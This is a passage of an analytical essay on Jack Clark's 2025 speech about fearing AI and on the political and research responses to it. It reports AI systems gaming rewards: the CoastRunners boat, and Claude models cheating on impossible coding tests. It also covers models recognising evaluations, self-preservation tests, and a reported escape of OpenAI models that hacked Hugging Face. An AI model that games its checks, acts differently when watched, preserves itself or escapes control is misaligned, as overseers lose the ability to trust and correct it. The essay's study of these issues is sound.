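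Clark then says that he is also optimistic, in the ordinary sense, that people can align AI so that it works "with us and for us", though success isn't certain. He gives no technical reason for this optimism. At the end, he says only that he takes heart from how many people are working on the problem, and how earnestly.

The press largely missed Clark's hopes for alignment. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Jack Clark compares AI breakthroughs to hammers that suddenly become self-aware* and an article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, both left them out. Mint emphasised that Clark was "deeply afraid" and reported that AI's situational awareness could be neither explained nor *controlled*. Clark had written "explain or predict", a considerably weaker claim. Readers of either article could easily have concluded that he expected things to end badly. Clark is partly to blame, because he spent one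 sentence on his hopes for alignment and several pages on monsters, boats and nightmares.

### The boat that never finished the race

Clark begins his case for fear by saying that, in his experience, AI systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter, and they behave strangely when those goals don't fit what people want. His first example is a friend who has manic episodes and announces that he's going to sell everything and drive out of state. Clark tells him to go to sleep and call tomorrow if he still feels the same way. A modern AI system, Clark says, would tell the friend that he was absolutely right.

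The second example is a boat-racing agent that Clark and Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent learned to play the video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries things and repeats whatever earns reward. The aim of the game is to win a boat race, but players get points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players.

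Clark retells this slightly differently in the speech. In 2016, he and Amodei wrote that the boat got its score *despite* catching fire. In 2025, the boat sets itself on fire so that it can reach the barrel again, and is "willing" to do so forever, which makes it sound determined. The 2016 version is less dramatic and probably more accurate, because the agent had no reason to avoid fire if burning didn't lower its score enough to matter.

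Google DeepMind (2020) gives a more technical explanation. The points for targets were a "shaping" reward, an extra reward given along the way to make the task easier to learn. Shaping is safe if it works like altitude, so that an agent loses on the way down whatever it gained on the way up and earns nothing by going in circles. But the boat kept its points and could earn more on every lap, so circling became the best strategy available.

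Clark asks whether the boat differs from a language model trained on a confusing reward that stands in for helpfulness. He answers, "You're absolutely right – there isn't." The wording is a joke about flattering chatbots, but he seems to believe there is no difference.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 theoretical paper that cites the boat, provides a good argument for his answer. It defines a stand-in reward as safe if doing better on it can never mean doing worse on the real goal. If the agent can choose among all possible strategies, including random ones, this is guaranteed only when either the stand-in or the real reward gives every strategy the same score. So almost any useful stand-in can fail in principle. But the result doesn't show how often this happens or how bad it is, and safe pairs of rewards do exist when the set of strategies is more limited.

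The history of human feedback also supports Clark. In 2016, he and Amodei suggested that a little of it might have stopped the boat from circling. Companies went on to train language models this way, and some people at The Curve suspected that this had made chatbots so flattering. According to Pariser, they reasoned that people give a thumbs up to answers they like, whether or not the answers are correct. If they're right, the fix proposed for the boat gave language models a similar problem, because approval is also a score that a system can earn without doing the job.

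But Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Clark cites elsewhere in the speech, shows some of the important differences. One evaluation gave models coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. A model could either admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Sonnet 4.5 cheated 53% of the time by default and 20% when explicitly instructed not to. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated 85% of the time with or without that instruction.

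Sonnet 3.7 was therefore like the boat on these tasks, since telling it to stop made no difference. Sonnet 4.5 still had the problem but responded to a plain request in English, which nobody could have made to the boat. Anthropic designed the tests to provoke cheating, so the results don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary use. Averaged over all its tests of this kind, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 cheated about half as much as the previous generation of Claude models and a quarter as much as Sonnet 3.7. It attributes most of the improvement to better training tasks and rewards, along with close monitoring. Clark and Amodei had recommended writing better rewards in 2016.

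Clark's example of the manic friend was also slightly out of date when he used it. In the same document, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 was dramatically less likely than earlier Claude models to go along with users who had lost touch with reality. But the model sometimes overcorrected. When a simulated user claimed that 10% of Americans lacked vitamin D, it said the real figure was 25–40%, but when the user claimed 70%, it said 5–25%. This supports Clark's more modest point that developers still can't get these systems to behave quite as people would consider appropriate.

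His comparison holds for the type of failure, in which a system gets reward for something close to what its makers want and learns to pursue that instead. It doesn't hold for how bad the failure is or how hard it is to fix, which matter more for deciding how afraid to be.

### Did Claude know that it was in a test?

Clark's main evidence that the pile of clothes is moving is the Sonnet 4.5 system card, which he says shows that signs of situational awareness "have jumped". The model sometimes seems to act as though it knows it is a tool. He compares this to working in a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and says, "I am a hammer, how interesting!"

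Claude Sonnet 4.5 does remark on being tested more often than earlier Claude models. In Anthropic's automated tests, it called out or refused a scenario as suspicious in about 13% of transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that it remarked on being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, an independent nonprofit, counted unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The scenarios were deliberately strange, so the comparison between models is more informative than any single percentage.

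Claude's remarks are less eerie than the hammer. In one transcript, a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and then switching to the opposite one as soon as Claude replied. After the third time, Claude said that it thought the user was testing it, and that "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025). Most people would have become suspicious too. Anthropic says that the scenarios that prompted these comments would generally look odd to a human reader, and that the model showed no superhuman ability to spot them.

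Clark doesn't mention two other results. When the UK institute asked Sonnet 4.5 directly to sort scenarios into tests and real use, it did about as well as earlier models. Its outputs had become much more likely to mention that a scenario might be a test, but it was not noticeably better at telling the two apart. Anthropic also thinks this change probably came from its safety training, which had recently covered more situations like the ones in the tests. The model may simply have learned what staged temptations look like from training on many of them.

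That explanation fits the numbers better than Clark's suggestion that systems show more awareness as they get bigger. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 is larger than its Sonnet 4, but it commented on the test less often in the UK institute's scenarios.

The hammer comparison also exaggerates how surprising it is for a model to say what it is. A talking hammer would be astonishing because hammers don't talk. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, some of it about AI systems and how people test them. Anthropic also trains its models to act as an AI assistant called Claude, so it would be stranger if Claude never said it was one.

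But the more serious worry is that test results stop being reliable, and that doesn't depend on what Claude is. Anthropic investigated this with 100 staged scenarios in which the model could protect its own interests by doing something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it pointed out that it was being tested.

The researchers then looked for patterns of activity inside the model that seemed to represent ideas like "fake or suspicious content", and suppressed them one at a time. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some patterns suppressed it also began to misbehave, in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing random patterns caused no misbehaviour. So some of the good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test, though most of it remained. Without any suppression, the older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of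 the scenarios.

*Transformer's Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* raised the possibility that the model was only pretending to be aligned. Anthropic answers that the results can be explained without deliberate deception, since noticing a test might just remind the model of its principles. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that test awareness had some effect but wasn't the main reason for the better safety results, noting that the model also improved in situations where it couldn't have known it was being tested. His conclusion also seems about right to me as a reading of the suppression experiments, though Anthropic concedes that the suppression might have damaged the model's reasoning in general.

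Two days after Clark published the speech, Willison quoted a passage from the system card for Anthropic's next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In it, Anthropic said it had decided not to report full results from its tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The new model had recognised so many of the scenarios as tests that the company no longer trusted the results to show how the model would behave in real life.

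Clark could have made a more balanced case from the same document, where Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 50% better than its safest earlier model on its main measure of misaligned behaviour. This result would have supported his optimism about alignment, for which he gave no evidence, although the model's awareness of tests makes the result harder to interpret.

### AI that helps to build the next AI

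Clark's last reason for fear is that he can see a path to AI systems designing their successors. In his account, AI was useless for AI development a few years earlier, then made programmers slightly faster, and by October 2025 was improving "bits of the next AI" with growing autonomy. He says this isn't yet self-improving AI, and asks where things will be in one or two years.

Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 support this description. The model made a small language-model training program run 5.5 times faster on average, compared with 4 times faster for an expert's solution. On a broader set of research tasks it scored 0.514, below the 0.6 at which Anthropic would have started to ask whether it could replace an entry-level researcher. The company also asked seven of its technical staff whether the model could fully replace a junior researcher, and all seven said no. Five estimated that it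 made them 15% to 40% more productive, and one estimated about 100%.

Clark then argues that the system starting to design its successor is also "increasingly self-aware", and therefore "will surely eventually" form its own ideas about what design it would prefer. He says it doesn't do this today, but he can't rule out that it will want to in the future.

Clark's evidence supports "can't rule out" but not "surely", which is a much stronger claim. Recognising a test is very different from having opinions about one's own design. A system would also need preferences about what it should become, and would have to keep them from one task to the next and act on them while doing engineering work for someone else. It could have such preferences without keeping them or acting on them.

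This step also conflicts with Clark's preface on one reading of "self-aware". If the term only describes how a system behaves, he needs evidence that this behaviour leads to the next one to justify his "therefore". If it means that there is someone inside who might come to want things, his argument depends on the question he said he could leave open.

Anthropic had looked for preferences of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said that it valued continuity and autonomy, but this consistently didn't affect its behavior when the subject wasn't under discussion. The UK institute tested it in scenarios where another model was about to replace it, and found that it acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 did. Given about 52,000 prompts that tempted it to deceive people for its own benefit, it did so twice.

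These results count against "surely", at least for the models of 2025. But they come from tests, and Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Clark's argument would have been stronger if he had connected this awareness to his claim about successors. Test awareness makes it harder to be confident that a model has no wishes about its successor, though it doesn't show that the model has any. That uncertainty would be a good reason for concern about letting the model work on its successor, whatever one's view about sentience.

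### What Clark asked for

Clark's remedies are much milder than his imagery. He wants people who work in AI to be honest about how they feel and, above all, to listen. He tells of one of his wife's relatives in Detroit, a schoolteacher, who dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a car that wouldn't move. The teacher honked and screamed, then realised it was a robot car and there was nothing to be done. Clark thinks many people now have dreams like this about AI. He wants his colleagues to spend less time explaining self-improving AI and bioweapons to the public, and more time hearing from labour groups, social groups and religious leaders.

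He then invites the public to make demands on companies like his own:

- People who worry about jobs should force the companies to share economic data.
- People who worry about mental health and children should force them to monitor for harm on their platforms and share what they find.
- People who worry about misaligned AI should force them to publish details about it.

Clark expects some kind of crisis, after which governments will be able to take far more drastic action than they can now. He wants disclosure rules in place by then so that governments have good information when they respond. This fits both his 2024 GPT-2 essay, which put monitoring ahead of control, and the fairy tale, in which the child can only turn on the light.

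Clark didn't ask for a pause, for licences or for any limit on what companies may build, and Anthropic's leaders didn't call for a slowdown until later. His request is surprisingly small for someone who has just described a creature that humanity must tame or lose to. Publishing details about a misaligned model only reduces the danger if somebody acts on them, and Clark leaves open who that would be and what they would do. He would probably say that this is why he wants to listen first, since he plans to "compose some policy solution" out of what people tell him.

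Disclosure rules would also be a fairly small burden on Anthropic, which had published the Sonnet 4.5 results voluntarily. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, soon attacked the company's motives. But the voluntary publication can also be read in Clark's favour, because the most worrying evidence in his speech came from his employer's tests of its own product.

As Pariser remembers it, the first question from the audience was why Clark was building the company and "these monsters" if he was so afraid of them. Clark answered that Anthropic could learn about the dangers by working at the frontier, make them public, and so push governments to pass the regulation needed to avert them. Pariser found him sincere but called this one of the wildest ideas he had ever heard. He compared it to someone who worries about climate change founding Shell to compete with Exxon, in order to be open about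 the harm and get every oil company regulated. His main objection was that a company that needs something like $100 billion from investors will usually end up doing what they want.

Clark also acknowledged a related problem that doesn't appear in the published text. Anthropic was nearing the point where the harms it disclosed could get it sued, putting its mission in conflict with its survival. He tentatively suggested a liability shield, or legal protection for companies that blow the whistle on themselves. This might get more information out of AI companies, but it could also protect them from lawsuits by people they had harmed.

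## How did critics and Anthropic answer the speech?

Clark ended his speech by inviting the public to make demands on AI companies. The most prominent response came from the White House a day after he published the text, and was about Anthropic's motives. Clark and then Amodei replied over the following week. Both wrote about start-ups and federal standards, and neither mentioned the speech's description of AI as a creature.

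### Eight days in October

When Clark shared the essay on X, he attached two graphs. According to Ingram's *Should we be afraid of AI?*, one showed AI models' coding scores rising to about 82% for Sonnet 4.5. The other showed signs of situational awareness rising from under 4% in Anthropic's Opus model to about 12% in Sonnet 4.5. Clark described the essay as his attempt to grapple with these "two empirical facts".

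David Sacks quoted Clark's post on Tuesday 14 October and wrote, "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Bloomberg covered the story the same day in Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

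A disagreement over state AI laws lay behind this. Nolan (2025) explains in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Sacks thought a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American companies down and could make them lose the race with China. Anthropic had opposed a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. It was also the only major AI company to back SB 53, a California law signed that September, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Sacks seems to have read Clark's speech as part of the same campaign.

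Clark's reply on X was friendly and did not discuss fear. He wrote that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, many of them start-ups, and that working with them had changed the company's views on regulation. He argued that simple rules would help everyone if a threshold protected small companies. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft, and asked, "Why not AI?" He also warned that without such rules the industry might get a harsh, reactive regime like the one for nuclear power, which he had also used as an example of bad regulation in the GPT-2 essay. He closed by offering to work with Sacks and his team.

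Clark was a little sharper with Bloomberg. He called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He explained that Anthropic had backed a state law only because Congress was slow.

Others soon took sides. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to regulate the whole country through California. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had invested in it. Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, endorsed Sacks in one word.

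Krishnan also made a more substantial argument, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI #138 Part 2*. Krishnan asked how many people at AI safety organisations put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, and how often they talk to people who use or sell AI in the real world. Clark had similarly told his colleagues in the speech to listen more. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who had been annoyed by Sacks's post, granted Krishnan several points, including that parts of the safety movement had relied too much on very short timelines.

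On 15 October, Bloomberg published a column by Dave Lee, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). Sacks denied that the administration was targeting the company, and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. He also accused Anthropic of consistently positioning itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". The accusation had some basis, since Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and had criticised the administration's policy on selling chips to China.

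### Amodei's statement

Amodei answered on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) presents it as a response to Sacks's attack on Clark, but Amodei doesn't name Sacks, Clark or the speech. He refers only to "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company's policies. He signed the statement, but Anthropic published it among its announcements and most of it uses "we", so it is closer to an official post than to his essays.

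He begins by saying that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril", and agrees with Vice President JD Vance that people should get as much benefit and as little harm from AI as possible. He then reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. He thinks everyone shares the goal of making AI benefit Americans and keeping America's lead in it.

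The longest part of the statement is a list of things on which Anthropic and the administration agreed or worked together:

- The Department of War had given Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million, and Claude was running on classified networks.
- The company was offering Claude to the whole federal government for $1.
- It had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported his efforts to expand energy supply.
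- It had put former senior Trump officials on an advisory council.

Much of this answers the accusation of being a foe and has little to do with regulatory capture, and even less with Clark's speech. Amodei neither repeated nor defended the creature image. He wrote about risk only in general terms and did not mention misalignment, situational awareness or AI that designs its successors.

Amodei came closest to the speech in a passage on political bias. He replied to accusations that Claude was left-wing by saying that nobody fully understands how models learn from their data and that developers are "never fully in control of their outputs". Clark had said much the same, as a reason to be afraid, when he described AI as grown and not made. Amodei used the point to explain why one slanted answer doesn't prove that a company is biased.

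The difference in urgency is also striking because Clark quotes Amodei in the speech. In Clark's account of their worried phone calls, Amodei replies, "There's very little time now," but in the statement he says only that AI is moving too fast to wait for Congress.

Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) called this damage control, but noted that Anthropic hadn't changed its positions. Amodei still defended SB 53, opposed the ten-year block on state laws and objected to selling advanced chips to China. The patriotic language wasn't new either, since Anthropic's earlier post *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* had argued for export controls and transparency as ways of "securing American AI leadership". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* was more critical, and described Amodei as listing positions that were obvious for the head of an American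 AI company.

Both Clark and Amodei changed their language when the audience was the White House and the subject was legislation. Clark dropped the creature metaphor when he replied to Sacks, before Amodei wrote anything, so the difference between them is not simply that Clark was frank and Amodei was careful.

The statement didn't end the tension between Anthropic and the Trump administration. On 4 December, Amodei was in Washington trying to repair relations, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025). By March 2026, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. That dispute was about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*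 (2026), so Clark's speech probably had little to do with it. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to disable its Mythos model for all users for two weeks (Fortune, 2026).

### Was the fear a commercial strategy?

If Anthropic wanted regulation to protect it from smaller rivals, it would probably have supported rules that are expensive to follow and opposed exemptions for small firms. A big company can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over billions in revenue, while a start-up can't.

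SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic's revenue was running at 14 times that threshold. The law therefore applies to Anthropic and its largest competitors, but not to the start-ups that Sacks said were being damaged.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the wave of state bills is also weak. Mowshowitz, a firm supporter of AI safety who accuses Sacks of lying, could remember only one state bill that Anthropic had outright endorsed, SB 53. He adds that Sacks had praised that bill a week earlier as a possible model for a national law. Anthropic had asked for weaker terms in SB 1047, a more demanding California bill from 2024, and then still didn't endorse it. Anthropic did help to defeat the federal block on state laws, which kept such bills possible. But the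 Senate rejected the block by 99 votes to 1, so Anthropic can hardly have been the main reason it failed.

None of this rules out a subtler commercial motive. Anthropic already published its safety policies, so a law requiring other large companies to do the same cost Anthropic very little and might have cost the others more. The advantage was probably small, since OpenAI said after the law passed that it could "live with it".

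One of Amodei's own arguments is also weaker than it looks. He wrote that damaging start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. But Anthropic could want start-ups that build apps on Claude to prosper and still want those that compete with it by training their own models to fail. The exemption is a better answer because it protects both kinds.

The charge is more plausible when it concerns open models, which anyone can download and run. After Anthropic warned about a cyberattack that used AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". Fortune reported that LeCun thought the warning was meant to get legislators to restrict open-source models. Meta had released many such models, so he also had an interest in the outcome.

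Anthropic's later proposals strengthened this objection. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei proposed that an outside body test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Passing a mandatory test may be expensive, unlike publishing a safety document. The threshold could also cover a large open model whose developer earns almost nothing from it. One reader in a Hacker News discussion of the essay accused Amodei of trying to make the process too expensive for open-source developers.

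Sacks renewed the charge that August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, traces the exchange to a podcast on which Gavin Baker, an investor, said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense", and it remains hearsay. Sacks argued that a regulator would make AI models queue for approval, like drivers at the Department of Motor Vehicles, while China went ahead without one.

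Amodei replied in a long post on X on Saturday 15 August. Fortune (2026) notes that this was unusual because he generally stays off social media. He said Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted firms with low revenue or low training spending, or covered only the most advanced models. He wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" but deal with their particular risks. The Code, an AI newsletter, reproduces a part of the post in which he backed testing open models once they get close to the frontier.

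Size thresholds settle only part of the argument. Sacks said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Exempting small firms does little about centralisation if the models that matter all come from a few large firms. Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, but he argues that fair institutions can spread power out. He compares them to courts, which can feel elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. Whether an AI regulator would work like a court depends on who runs it and what it can forbid, so the disagreement is partly about trust in government.

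Baker's other complaint makes the commercial theory harder to believe. He thought Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, increasing opposition to data centres and making business difficult for the whole industry. If so, they would be a poor way to advertise, because they would hurt Anthropic too. They could still help Anthropic relative to its rivals, for instance with customers who want a cautious supplier, but that is a much more limited claim than Sacks's.

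Three days after Sacks's post, Albergotti (2025) judged Clark and Amodei to be sincere in the Semafor article *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Drawing on "many years of experience in weighing corporate BS", he wrote that they "aren't faking it". He saw a genuine disagreement about the technology, in which Sacks expected gradual improvement and healthy competition, while Clark thought it was too early to assume that because AI might learn to improve itself. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with no commercial reason to help Anthropic, also found it "obvious" that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

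These are judgements of character and could be wrong. The dates are better evidence. In 2016, when Clark and Amodei wrote about the boat that wouldn't finish its race, they worked at a nonprofit and Anthropic didn't exist. The fear seems very likely to have come before the business. But sincere people can also support rules that happen to suit them, and believing in the cause may make that easier, so the rules deserve scrutiny whether or not Clark means what he says.

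### Is "creature" the wrong word?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, thought the speech was a good guide to what many people inside AI companies believe. Other readers thought Clark had talked himself into something mystical. Ingram quotes an X user who complained that the essay "unnecessarily mystifies what are fundamentally engineered systems". The user argued that language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and that impressive results only show that the tool is "working as intended". Another reader compared Clark to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that his company's AI was sentient.

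The comparison with Lemoine is unfair, because Clark says in his preface that his argument doesn't need sentience. That also answers The Decoder's version of the objection, that these systems are advanced pattern matchers and not conscious entities, because Clark could agree and still be afraid.

"Working as intended" is a different claim, and it is hard to defend, because nobody at Anthropic intended Sonnet 4.5 to cheat on more than half of a set of impossible coding tasks. The user also pointed out that people don't call stock markets mystical because no single person can predict them. That is a fair complaint about Clark's tone and his word "creature", but the example supports his fear, since stock markets do crash and governments regulate them partly because they are unpredictable.

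LeCun is the best-known sceptical researcher. Ingram quotes his earlier remark that nobody should worry about superintelligence until there is at least "a hint of a design" for something cleverer than a house cat. This argument about capability is now a poor reason to ignore AI. Cats are still better than these systems at many things, but Kahn reports that by August 2026 OpenAI models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

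Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more serious case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published before the speech. They don't deny that AI is powerful or complicated, but they argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also reject the idea of AI "as an agent in determining its future".

Clark's preface doesn't answer this, because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on whether AI is sentient either. They disagree with him about control. If they are right, calling AI a creature directs attention to what it might want, when people should be asking what companies and governments do with it. Clark would presumably reply that calling AI a tool draws attention away from its own behavior, since people don't check whether a tool behaves differently because someone is watching.

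The Hugging Face attack partly supports each side. OpenAI's models did things that their operators hadn't authorised, which no ordinary tool does. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, tightened its test environments and monitored its models' reasoning more closely. Those are fairly normal engineering responses to an accident, and if they are enough, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right about control. The word "creature" is a useful warning that these systems can surprise their makers, but a poor guide to what to do next. That may be why Clark and Amodei both left it out when they had to discuss a law.

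### Why does a frightened company keep building?

Some critics believe Clark completely and object for that reason. Albergotti reports a video debate in which Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed that people at Anthropic are genuinely worried. He thought this made the company's mission hypocritical, because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem to work on. He called Anthropic "arguably the biggest offenders at tractability washing", which seems to mean making a possibly unsolvable problem look manageable by treating it as ordinary work. Shapira argued that if even the most worried company is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

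His opponent in the debate, the YouTuber Rob Miles, defended Anthropic only in part. He thought it was well placed to handle the safety problem but should change its approach to governments and tell them that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence.

Clark's best answer is still the one he gave at The Curve, that a company at the frontier can expose the dangers and so push governments to act. Amodei also promises in his statement that there are "risks we will not take, even if they would make money", but he doesn't say which ones. Neither man was replying to Shapira, and neither explains what Anthropic would do if the problem turned out to be unsolvable.

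Clark's answer relies on two assumptions. One is that other companies would build powerful AI anyway, so Anthropic's withdrawal would remove a careful developer without stopping the race. Shapira disputes this, arguing that Anthropic's participation makes it more acceptable for the others to continue. Clark's assumption is very hard to test, because nobody can observe the AI industry without Anthropic in it.

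The other assumption is that governments will listen. Sacks's reaction showed that they may not. Clark published his fears along with evidence from his company's tests, and the president's AI adviser treated them as a sales technique. A university or charity giving the same warning would have been much harder to accuse of regulatory capture. Anthropic has better information than outsiders because it works at the frontier, but that work also gives people a reason to distrust what the company says.

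The plan looked somewhat better by August 2026. In his post on X, Amodei said the administration was reportedly moving toward testing frontier models before their release. He recalled that six months earlier, most of the industry was still trying to block state rules, with no federal rules in sight. Pre-release testing is the kind of government action Clark hoped disclosure would lead to. But the reported move came a month after the Hugging Face attack, which may have persuaded officials more than anything Anthropic had published.

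## How did Clark's account of misalignment differ from Amodei's and the company's?

Amodei left Clark's description of AI as a creature out of his reply to the White House, but he published an essay about misalignment six months before Clark's speech and a much longer one three months after. He goes further than Clark in explaining how misalignment might come about and how it could end, while Clark says more about how it makes him feel.

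Anthropic's official position is harder to determine. In July 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems, and it changed its explanation over the next two months.

### Nobody can see inside

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei traces many of the dangers of AI to the fact that nobody understands how the systems work. A delivery app lets someone tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but nobody can say precisely why a language model summarising a document chose one word over another. Amodei quotes Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, as saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the process to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria. Developers choose the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results.

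Clark used almost the same words at The Curve that October. The idea of growing an AI was already common among Anthropic's founders, though his audience may have taken it as part of the fairy tale about the creature.

Amodei argued that, because of this ignorance, developers can't predict misaligned behaviour and so can't rule it out, but they also can't easily prove that the danger exists. He wrote that nobody had yet seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in "truly real-world scenarios". That left theoretical arguments, which some people found completely convincing and others laughable, and he could "sympathize with both reactions".

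Watching what a model does can't settle the argument, because a deceptive model would hide its deception. Amodei compares this to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. His solution is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers at Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts in a medium-sized Claude model, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion. In one experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

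Amodei hoped these methods would become a kind of MRI scan for AI, and said he would "bet strongly" on that happening within five to ten years. But he thought AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, powerful AI could arrive years before anyone can inspect it properly.

Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how such systems work, but he mostly treats this ignorance as a research problem to be solved in limited time. He asks for more scientists to work on it, for laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and for export controls that would give democracies more time.

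### Neither impossible nor inevitable

Nine months later, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, all of them far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He listed five things that a national security adviser should worry about:

1. The country might have hostile goals of its own. Amodei calls this "autonomy risks", and it is where he discusses misalignment.
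2. Terrorists might use some of its people to cause destruction.
3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. It might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, just by taking part peacefully in the economy.
5. All the change that it brings might destabilise the world in other ways.

Amodei lists misalignment first among five dangers, but he doesn't present the list as a ranking. The other four would remain even if AI systems did exactly what people told them, so he doesn't think solving alignment would be enough.

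Amodei then considers two opposite views of misalignment. He thinks the evidence already rules out the first, which is that misalignment can't happen because developers train models to follow instructions. People who hold this view argue that nobody worries about a Roomba murdering people, since it has nowhere to get the impulse from. But AI companies have seen their models develop obsessions, flatter people, deceive, blackmail and cheat, even though the companies want them to follow instructions.

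Others think that training will inevitably produce an AI that seeks power. Developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug. On this view, having more power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general. Once it is capable enough, they expect it to treat the real world as another task and take control from people.

Amodei thinks this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. The argument depends on a model pursuing a single narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they learn from. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal.

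Amodei's own argument needs fewer assumptions. He argues that models develop many kinds of strange behaviour for many reasons, and that some of it will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. As models become more capable, the same kind of flaw could do much more damage, perhaps eventually to all of humanity.

Amodei's examples are more extreme than anything in Clark's speech. A model might rebel because it was trained on so much science fiction in which AI rebels. It might take moral ideas too far and decide to exterminate humanity for eating animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game and has to defeat all the other players. Or it might develop a personality that people would call paranoid or violent in a human.

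Amodei concludes that misalignment isn't inevitable, or even probable, "from first principles", but is "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". He doesn't give a figure for that probability. He also thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts "decisively and carefully", though there he is talking about all five dangers.

The argument is hard to refute partly because Amodei claims so little. The fraction of strange behaviour that is destructive could be large or tiny, and readers need to know which to decide how worried to be. Amodei has a good reason for not telling them, since he thinks nobody can predict from theory how these systems will behave. But that should also make people doubt his judgement that the odds are good.

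### Where Clark and Amodei disagree

Clark and Amodei agree that developers don't fully understand AI, that it already misbehaves and that people can probably align it. But they describe different kinds of failure.

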